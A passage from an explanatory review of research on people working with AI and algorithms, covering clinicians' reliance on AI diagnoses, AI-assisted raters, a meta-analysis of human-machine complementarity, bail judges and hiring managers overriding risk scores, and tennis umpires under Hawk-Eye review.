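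Cusacovich and colleagues studied the assistant's natural errors and, as a control, also ran it during consultations in which the doctor could not see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched that suggestion in 55.8% of consultations with the assistant visible and 38.8% with it hidden. More than two-thirds of the apparent over-reliance might therefore have been doctors making the same mistake on their own. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

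Specialists may also catch many natural errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of the medical language model AMIE, general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually spotted these details, and their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE than without it. Many of the invented details were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and may have been easier to notice than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

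### Whether fluent reasons help or mislead

Fluent explanations might make a wrong answer harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this worry plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. An experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, comes close to a direct test. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, the largest effects in the study.

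If these figures are percentage points, the explanations improve laypeople's accuracy overall only when the AI is right in more than about 62% of cases. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and Xu suggests this is because they could check an explanation against what they already knew. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. But even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This need not conflict with the good results of the group that saw GPT-4's opinion first in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In that trial, GPT-4 alone outscored the unaided clinicians, and deferring to it usually helped.

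The form of the explanation can matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. Some radiologists had no help. The others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

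Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find GPT-4's errors. Their own figures make this doubtful. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on a list. In the cases where its answer and explanation were equally good in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage. Across all cases, an advantage remains after adjusting for the quality of the advice, so the reasoning may help somewhat, but better advice probably explains part of the gain.

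Physicians use lists of possible diagnoses to keep alternatives in mind, but radiologists who saw such a list followed its top answer in at least 63% of the cases where that answer was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

### People who check AI output with AI's help

Companies that build language models pay people to judge the models' output, for example by marking false statements, and use these judgements to train and test later models. As the output gets longer and harder to check, the raters may need help from an AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of such help, in which raters recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers had trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the web, select quotations, reason about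 each claim and give a verdict. This model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated how often its usable answers agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of several raters was right 71.3%. Using the vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. This is complementarity, although the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the accuracy.

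They then tested nine kinds of help on the 280 difficult sentences, with different raters for each kind. The table shows how often individual raters were right with no help and with two of the nine kinds. The last figure can be calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | All difficult sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
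| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when correct but misled them badly when wrong. Raters who saw only the quotations still benefited from the AI's searching but had to reach their own conclusion. No other kind of help raised accuracy significantly. When the AI argued both for and against the sentence, raters did not over-rely on it, but they did no better than with no help and may have ignored the arguments.

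Financial incentives did not eliminate the over-reliance. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, yet those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The effort of checking is therefore unlikely to fully explain the over-reliance. Either the AI's argument persuaded people, or they couldn't find its mistakes even when they tried.

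When several raters who were shown the quotations voted on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, since many had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. The AI had not changed, so the best form of help depended on the raters' skill.

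*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with newer models, found the benefit hard to reproduce. It collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its answer deceptive. Voting in groups of three, unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0%, which is the highest score possible from choosing between their answers.

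Two kinds of help failed to realize that potential. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The groups' overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, but these averages combine large changes in opposite directions. With Sonnet's help, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. The pattern was the same with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign the help, so differences between raters may explain some of the change.

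The screen did not show raters which answer Sonnet favoured, so they were not simply deferring to it. Yet in a test of spotting deception, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another of its answers was right, raters who picked one of the answers chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The answer that misled Sonnet, or Sonnet's reasons for it, apparently misled people too. Gemini's help often left raters little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts.

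Shi and colleagues, like Jain and colleagues, also tried collecting both the human and AI answers and then choosing between them. Across 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to their errors. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Jain and colleagues had a fairly reliable measure of confidence for a single task, whereas Shi and colleagues applied the same rules to eight sets of questions, two of which they had not used to set the rules.

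Unaided people still had something to add. The correlation between their errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's, so a person was a better partner for either model than the other model was. But these people had not seen a model's answer, and both kinds of help made people's errors more like the model's.

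## Pooled experiments: how often the combination beats the better party

In many of the experiments so far, people did better with the machine than without it but worse than the machine alone. To find out how general this is, Vaccaro and colleagues did a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of separate studies. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well people did with the machine. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several kinds of help or measured several outcomes.

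### One set of results, two standards

Some experiments measure accuracy, others speed or the quality of a text. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose people alone average 70% correct, people with the machine average 75%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same gain would give a g of 1, so a large g does not always mean a large gain in accuracy.

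On average, people with the machine did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. They did not achieve complementarity, because they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The first result is easy to achieve when the machine is better than the people, as it was in 249 of the 370 comparisons. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people in such experiments could improve just by following the machine every time.

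Although the average is negative, people working with the machine on decision tasks scored by accuracy beat the better party in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). This count includes wins small enough to be due to chance.

### Where combinations gain and where they lose

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table gives the average g for people with the machine against each baseline.

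| Comparisons | Number | Against the better party | Against the person alone | Against the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

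(Where the person is stronger, the first two figures measure the same thing. They differ because each column comes from a separate statistical model. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 comparisons on their own, both figures were 0.39.)

The largest difference is between the first two rows. Combinations gained where the person was stronger and lost where the machine was.

In decision tasks, people choose from a set of options or give a number, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance (interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because creative work leaves routine parts for the machine to fill in. There may be a simpler reason. The last two columns show that in creation tasks the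 combination beat the machine by more than it beat the person, so the person was probably the stronger party on average. In decision tasks it was the other way round. Combining may therefore have worked better in creation tasks partly because people still did those tasks better than machines.

The same caution applies to the improvement over time. In 2020 the machines were generally stronger than the people, but by 2023 the two were about even. Researchers may have learned to design better combinations, or they may have picked tasks that were harder for machines.

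Neither explanations nor showing the machine's confidence made a significant difference. The g against the better party was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence shown and −0.29 without it. These averages could hide opposite effects on right and wrong answers, like those in the skin-diagnosis experiment.

### One design, three tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues use the experiment on hotel reviews and birds described at the start to illustrate why it matters whether the person or the machine is stronger. People working with the machine did better than either people or the machine alone on the birds but worse than the machine alone on the reviews, although the details complicate the example.

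Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online and gave each of them 30 cases. The simulated machine was right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another, or 73% overall, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Some participants saw only its answers. Others also saw a notice on each difficult case giving the machine's accuracy for that kind of case.

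The earlier figures for people with the machine, 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds, match those for participants who saw the notices. Without the notices, the machine's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task.

On the reviews, the notices did not help people with the difficult cases. Each review was either genuine or fake, so when a notice gave the machine's accuracy as only 20%, people should have chosen the opposite answer. If they had done this whenever a notice appeared and followed the machine otherwise, they could have got 26 of the 30 right (87%) without reading any reviews. On the birds, the notices named the species that the machine confused, and people could look at the picture again. For two kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only the machine's answers did worse than people with no machine, but people who also saw the notices did not.

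People were the stronger party in a third task, classifying satellite images, but that was not enough to produce a gain. They were right about 90% of the time on their own, and neither the machine nor the notices made a significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues think that people this accurate had little room to improve and could already spot the machine's errors.

### Do stronger people judge better when to defer?

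Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the machine are also better at deciding when to trust it. This judgement matters because in more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input. But simpler explanations account for much of the pattern.

If people switched to the machine's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who was right, their final accuracy in a yes-or-no task would fall between their unaided accuracy and the machine's. That is enough to explain why people improve but don't catch up with the machine when it is stronger. But it can't explain why they also improve when they are stronger than the machine. In those tasks, they must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad or, when estimating numbers, have benefited from errors that cancelled out.

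However, they need not have had more of that ability than people in other tasks. In the earlier example, a doctor is right for 80 of 100 patients and a program is right for 70. They disagree on 30 patients, and the doctor is right about 20 of those. If she accepts the program's answer for half of the 10 she has wrong, and for a fifth of the 20 she has right, she gains 5 patients and loses 4. Her total is then 81, which is better than either alone. If instead she is right for 70 and the program for 80, the same rates gain her 10 patients and lose her 2, for a total of 78. She improves by 8 patients instead of 1, but still does worse than the program.

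The pattern would therefore appear even if everyone were equally good at deciding when to defer, as long as they started from their own answers and were reluctant to change them. The kidney doctors who rejected half of GPT-5's correct suggestions are an example of this reluctance. To test whether stronger people defer more wisely, researchers would need to count accepted corrections and accepted errors separately, both in tasks where people are stronger and in tasks where they are weaker.

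Room for improvement explains the result on the satellite images but not the difference between the reviews and the birds. The better party was right on 73% of the reviews and 81% of the birds, so the reviews left more room for improvement, yet the combination fell short there. A likelier reason is that people alone were right on only 55% of the reviews, barely better than guessing, so they had little to add to the machine's answer.

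### What the averages leave out

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation in g, measured against the better party, to real differences between comparisons rather than to chance in sampling participants. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their estimates imply that 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9. A hospital can therefore infer very little about its own program from the average of −0.23.

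The baseline is also slightly too high when the person and the machine perform about equally well, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever was lucky in that experiment. The gain over people alone may instead be overstated, with the true figure below 0.64. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains in that comparison, possibly because disappointing results went unpublished.

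A reviewer of an early draft, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected to comparing the combination with the better party. The reviewer argued that either the person or the machine is clearly better on average at most tasks, so combining them is unlikely to raise average performance, and that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions to catch rare but serious errors. The reviewer also said that researchers tend to study tasks that machines do well. Vaccaro and colleagues replied with examples of experiments in which the combination had beaten both, and in their article they recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. But many of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy, so the pooled figures can't show whether people caught the rare errors that matter most.

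Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In one, a system classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to people. The combination reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the machine alone. In another, people edited summaries written by a machine, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves.

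The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

Measured against the better party, the combination had an average g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though the difference could be chance. The gap was wider when the machine explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the machine was right. This is plausible, but the figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 comparisons, its interval includes zero, and no study randomly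 varied feedback. Even if feedback helps, people in many workplaces get it only for cases in which someone acted, which can mislead them, as de Véricourt and Gurkan show with their model.

Berger and colleagues also cite a broader criticism by Hullman, Kale and Hartline. In some experiments, even a perfectly rational participant would not have had enough information to work out the right response. Researchers cannot treat every departure from the best answer in those experiments as evidence of bias.

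### Generative AI and medicine

The 2024 results imply that combinations will beat the better party less often if machines overtake people on more tasks. Suppose the averages stay at −0.54 where the machine is stronger and 0.46 where the person is. If the share of comparisons in which the machine is stronger rises from about two-thirds to 90%, the overall average falls from about −0.2 to −0.44.

Results for generative AI so far fit that prediction but do not establish it. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, estimates the combination's average effect relative to the better party at −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18 that overlaps the earlier one. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and those came from 54 experiments. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the average effect is −0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed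 work, so many of its experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

People with generative AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. In the second case, the person alone is the better party, so the earlier gain of about 0.4 has not clearly recurred. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results against both baselines, and explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because they tested many overlapping features.

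AI agents found the papers for the update and extracted the figures. A checking agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked.

The pattern is similar in medicine. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that the AI generally helped, but that the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first. This is another reason to doubt that answering first is a reliable remedy, although the studies that used each order may have differed in other ways.

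The pooled medical evidence on language models is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. The two that measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way together suggest that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with a model, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are consistent with almost any effect. Two others show a gain of about 5 percentage points in overall scores for diagnosis and management. Where studies also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always beat it.

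Results look better when nobody has to decide how far to trust the machine. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has often beaten both. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which combining several people with several AIs produced the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AIs made different mistakes. The study used written cases rather than real patients.

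## Observed decisions: judges, hiring managers and umpires

Unlike most participants in the pooled experiments, judges and hiring managers decide real cases for years. Court and company records show how often they went against a machine's recommendation, but rarely what would have happened if they had followed it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When police in the United States charge someone with a crime, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant until the trial. A released defendant may fail to come to court or may be arrested again. A detained one can do neither, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Data like these have *selective outcomes*: the decision determines whether anyone ever observes the truth. (Verification bias comes from the same gap, seen from inside the decision.)

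In a hypothetical example, an algorithm rates 60 of 100 defendants as a low risk for missing court and recommends releasing them. The judge, who has met the defendants, also releases 60, but not all the same ones.

| | Released by the judge | Of these, miss court | Detained by the judge | Of these, would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 45 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| High score | 15 | 6 | 25 | 15 |

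Of the 60 people the judge releases, 9 (15%) miss court. If the court had followed the algorithm, 12 of 60 (20%) would have missed it, so the judge is better. But a researcher cannot see the last column. If he scores the algorithm only on the low-score defendants whom the judge released, he finds that 3 of 45 (7%) missed court and concludes that the algorithm would halve the judge's rate. That 7% is low because the judge had detained the other 15 low-score defendants, most of whom would have missed court.

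This mistake disappears only if the judge's choices among low-score defendants are unrelated to their real risk. The more information she has that the algorithm lacks, the more unfair the comparison is to her.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges receive similar defendants but release different shares of them. Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Suppose a more lenient judge in the invented court releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and the outcomes of all 80 are on record. The algorithm then detains the 20 of them with the highest scores, which leaves 60, as many as the stricter judge released. The 60 include 54 with low scores, 8 of whom miss court, and 6 with high scores, 3 of whom miss court. In total, 11 of the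 60 miss court, or 18%, so the comparison now correctly favors the stricter judge, whose rate was 15%.

The method still makes the algorithm look slightly better than its true rate of 20%, because the lenient judge had already detained 6 low-score defendants, 4 of whom would have missed court. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, so their conclusions about how judges decide hold only if the judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and apply the same standard to every defendant.

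Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use differences in leniency another way, to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score. In the example, the stricter judge releases 75% of low-score defendants, and 6.7% of those she releases miss court. The lenient judge releases 90%, and 14.8% miss court. Extending a straight line through these two points predicts that about 20% would miss court if everyone were released, which matches the true rate. They repeat this for many score cut-offs to compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

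This method requires an assumption about people whom no judge in the data releases. If the few defendants whom even lenient judges detain are much riskier than the rest, the line will end too low and make the algorithm look better than it is.

### Bounds on the missing outcomes

A more cautious researcher can calculate the lowest and highest rates that the missing outcomes allow. The algorithm's rate is 5% (3 in 60) if none of the 15 low-score defendants whom the stricter judge detained would have missed court, and 30% (18 in 60) if all of them would have. The judge's 15% lies between these bounds, so they don't show who is better. With bounds this simple, the share of judges in Angelova and colleagues' data who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

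The lenient judge's records narrow the range. She released 54 of 60 similar low-score defendants, and 8 of them missed court. If she had released the other 6 too, between 8 and 14 of the 60 would have missed court, or 13% to 23%, which still includes 15%. Bounds need fewer assumptions than a straight-line estimate, but they often don't settle the question.

Rambachan uses such bounds to test judges for mistakes that neither private information nor unusual preferences could explain. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose chance of missing court she puts above 40%. If she predicts well, then whatever she learns in the courtroom, the average risk in every group of defendants will be at most 40% among those she releases and above 40% among those she detains. But if half of the men she releases with long arrest records miss court, while at most 35% of the men she detains with short records would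 have done so, no single cut-off fits her decisions, and she must have misjudged some defendants' risk.

The test requires the researcher to assume which traits could change how much risk the judge will tolerate, and to compare only defendants who are alike in those traits. For example, if race were such a trait, the test would compare defendants of the same race. If every trait could affect her tolerance, any pattern of decisions would be defensible, so the test could not rule any out.

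Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York City judges he studied, who sat between 2008 and 2013, made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would miss court. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants whose records put them at very low or very high risk, because judges responded too little to the difference between these groups.

He also calculated how welfare would change if an algorithm replaced these judges. His measure of welfare weighs missed court dates against the number of people detained, and he assumed the worst about the outcomes nobody saw. If the algorithm decided only the very safe and very risky cases in which judges erred, welfare would never fall and could rise by up to 20%. If it decided every case, welfare could fall by up to 25%, depending on the weights. Like the radiology experiment, this favours dividing the cases between people and the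 algorithm.

### Judges who overrule a recommendation

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges who see an algorithm's recommendation make better decisions than the algorithm alone. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The version they studied was in use from 2016 to early 2020. It recommended release, with or without regular check-ins, in about 84% of cases.

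Judges saw the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, along with details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges. They often overrode the recommendation in both directions.

An override alone is weak evidence about a judge's skill, because she may simply want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare her with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she releases 70% of defendants, they estimate how many of the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. However lenient she is, her own figure can differ from this estimate only if she ranks defendants differently from the algorithm.

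The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen overrides by tossing a coin. The results were similar with other ways of extending the line, with other definitions of misconduct (including one that weighted each type by its cost to society), and within groups of defendants by race, age and charge.

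The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so their overrides helped. A court would struggle to identify these judges without the kind of count that Meehl recommended. They overrode the algorithm as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their politics and years of experience were also similar. The one clear difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

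To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the first. The imitation leaves out anything else that influences judges in the courtroom. The better judges did better than their imitations, so those other influences were useful to them, while the other judges did worse than theirs, so for them the influences were mostly noise.

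Some of that noise is visible in the records. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from the officials who had interviewed the defendant. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable gain in safety. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. These differences are only suggestive, because judges who differ in one habit probably differ in others.

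Most judges with the algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. This is evidence about complementarity, but it doesn't show whether the scores improved the judges' decisions (augmentation), because all the judges had the scores and might have done even worse without them. Testing for augmentation would require providing the scores in some cases and withholding them in others.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

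Employers have the same problem as courts, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple, repetitive service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms spent weeks training workers, but half of those who left had stayed 99 days or less, so length of stay was an important measure of a good hire.

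The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (48% of them), yellow (32%) or red (20%). Managers saw the rating and could ignore it. Because locations adopted the test at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about a quarter longer. Unlike the bail study, this is good evidence of augmentation, though the firms chose to buy the test and may have been the ones with the most to gain from it.

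Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who more often overrode the test hired better people. They calculated an exception rate by counting the pairs in which a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour, then dividing by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has hired the yellow over two greens, which makes two pairs. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is a third. The average across 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

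Managers who overrode the test more often hired workers who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they overrode it only when they knew better. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers overrode it more often. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

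This pattern does not prove that the overrides caused the worse outcomes. A manager with poor judgement may override the test often and also choose badly among the greens. Hoffman and colleagues have better evidence from applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month, so their outcomes are known. Greens passed over for a red hire stayed 14% longer than that hire did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be chance.

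The data also record hires but not job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green applicant has declined an offer appears to have overridden the test. The results hold, however, in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this would happen less often. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues could check output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that it was higher for managers who made more exceptions.

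These results show that managers who often overrode the test would probably have done better to override it less, but not that every override was a mistake. The jobs were also simple and done alone. The managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of scientific grants in which reviewers' opinions did contain useful information missing from applicants' CVs.

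The evidence from medicine is also mixed. One study that Angelova and colleagues review found that most departures from the guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

### Goals other than accuracy

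Researchers who call an override a mistake assume they know what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Bail suits this kind of research unusually well, because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. But a judge passing sentence may legitimately weigh several aims, so a decision that is poorly matched to the risk of reoffending might still be a good one.

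Even in bail decisions, judges respond to more than risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed throughout. A researcher who saw only the weeks before the election would have overestimated how much these judges trusted the algorithm.

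A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's prediction. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes the judge's risk of blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge is easier to blame when the algorithm advised against release than when it recommended release.

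The models of limited attention and of learning treat machine input as evidence about the case, so they do not include this effect. A laboratory experiment in which nobody is blamed for their decisions would not detect it either. The effect also makes anchoring harder to identify in court records, because a judge who moves towards the recommendation may be protecting herself without having changed her opinion of the defendant.

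### Umpires under electronic review

Tennis avoids most of these difficulties. A ball lands either in or out, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye records where, whether or not anybody disputes the call. The umpires have almost no private information that could justify a different answer. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares calls in men's professional matches before and after players could challenge them (109 matches before, 589 after). It treats Hawk-Eye's readings, which have an average error of 3.6 mm, as the truth.

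From 2006, players could challenge a call. A large screen in the stadium then showed Hawk-Eye's result, and wrong calls were overturned. Umpires made their calls without seeing any output from Hawk-Eye, knowing only that they might be corrected in public.

Umpires then began to call the closest balls "in" more often. They had wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, and that share rose by 8.6 percentage points. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. The table gives errors per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between the matches.

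| | No review | With review, first call | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out ball called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| In ball called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All errors | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The mix of errors clearly changed, but it is less certain whether umpires also made fewer errors before correction. After adjustment, their error rate was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that they became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes, which had been a common worry.

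The rules may explain why umpires came to prefer wrongly calling a ball in to wrongly calling it out. After a wrong "in" call, play goes on, and a reversal usually just gives the point to the other player. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and if it is reversed, the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, a decision the players may also dispute. Umpires who want to avoid arguments therefore have reason to call "in" when unsure.

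Almog and colleagues also looked for this motive within single matches, where the tournament and the officials stay the same. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. After an overturned "in" call, they shifted 6.7 points the other way, though this could be chance. Players choose when to challenge, so these figures are only suggestive. They still matter because the main comparison includes only seven tournaments from before review, and most of the others were different events. In events held under both systems, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically clear.

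Boyacı and colleagues also predict that a machine can reduce one kind of error and increase another, but in their main model the cause is a report that arrives before the decision. For the umpires, the consequences of being wrong changed instead. The version of the model with unequal stakes covers this case. It predicts that someone for whom a wrong "out" becomes more serious will say "in" on weaker evidence. The tennis evidence therefore fits the model's account of stakes but doesn't test its main prediction, which is about advice.

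The guarantee that accuracy never falls also does not apply when the stakes change. Umpires' error rate before correction rose from 32% to 39% on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, which are among the hardest calls in the game.

The errors that matter to the organisers are those that remain after challenges. If umpires had kept calling as before, and players had caught the same fraction of each kind of error, 10.2 errors per 100 close calls would have remained. Because the umpires changed how they called, only 9.0 remained. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the umpires' response would have made review less valuable. The same could happen in a hospital that used a program to check its doctors' decisions afterwards. If the program mostly exposed missed cancers, doctors would probably order more needless biopsies.

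## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and cancer screening

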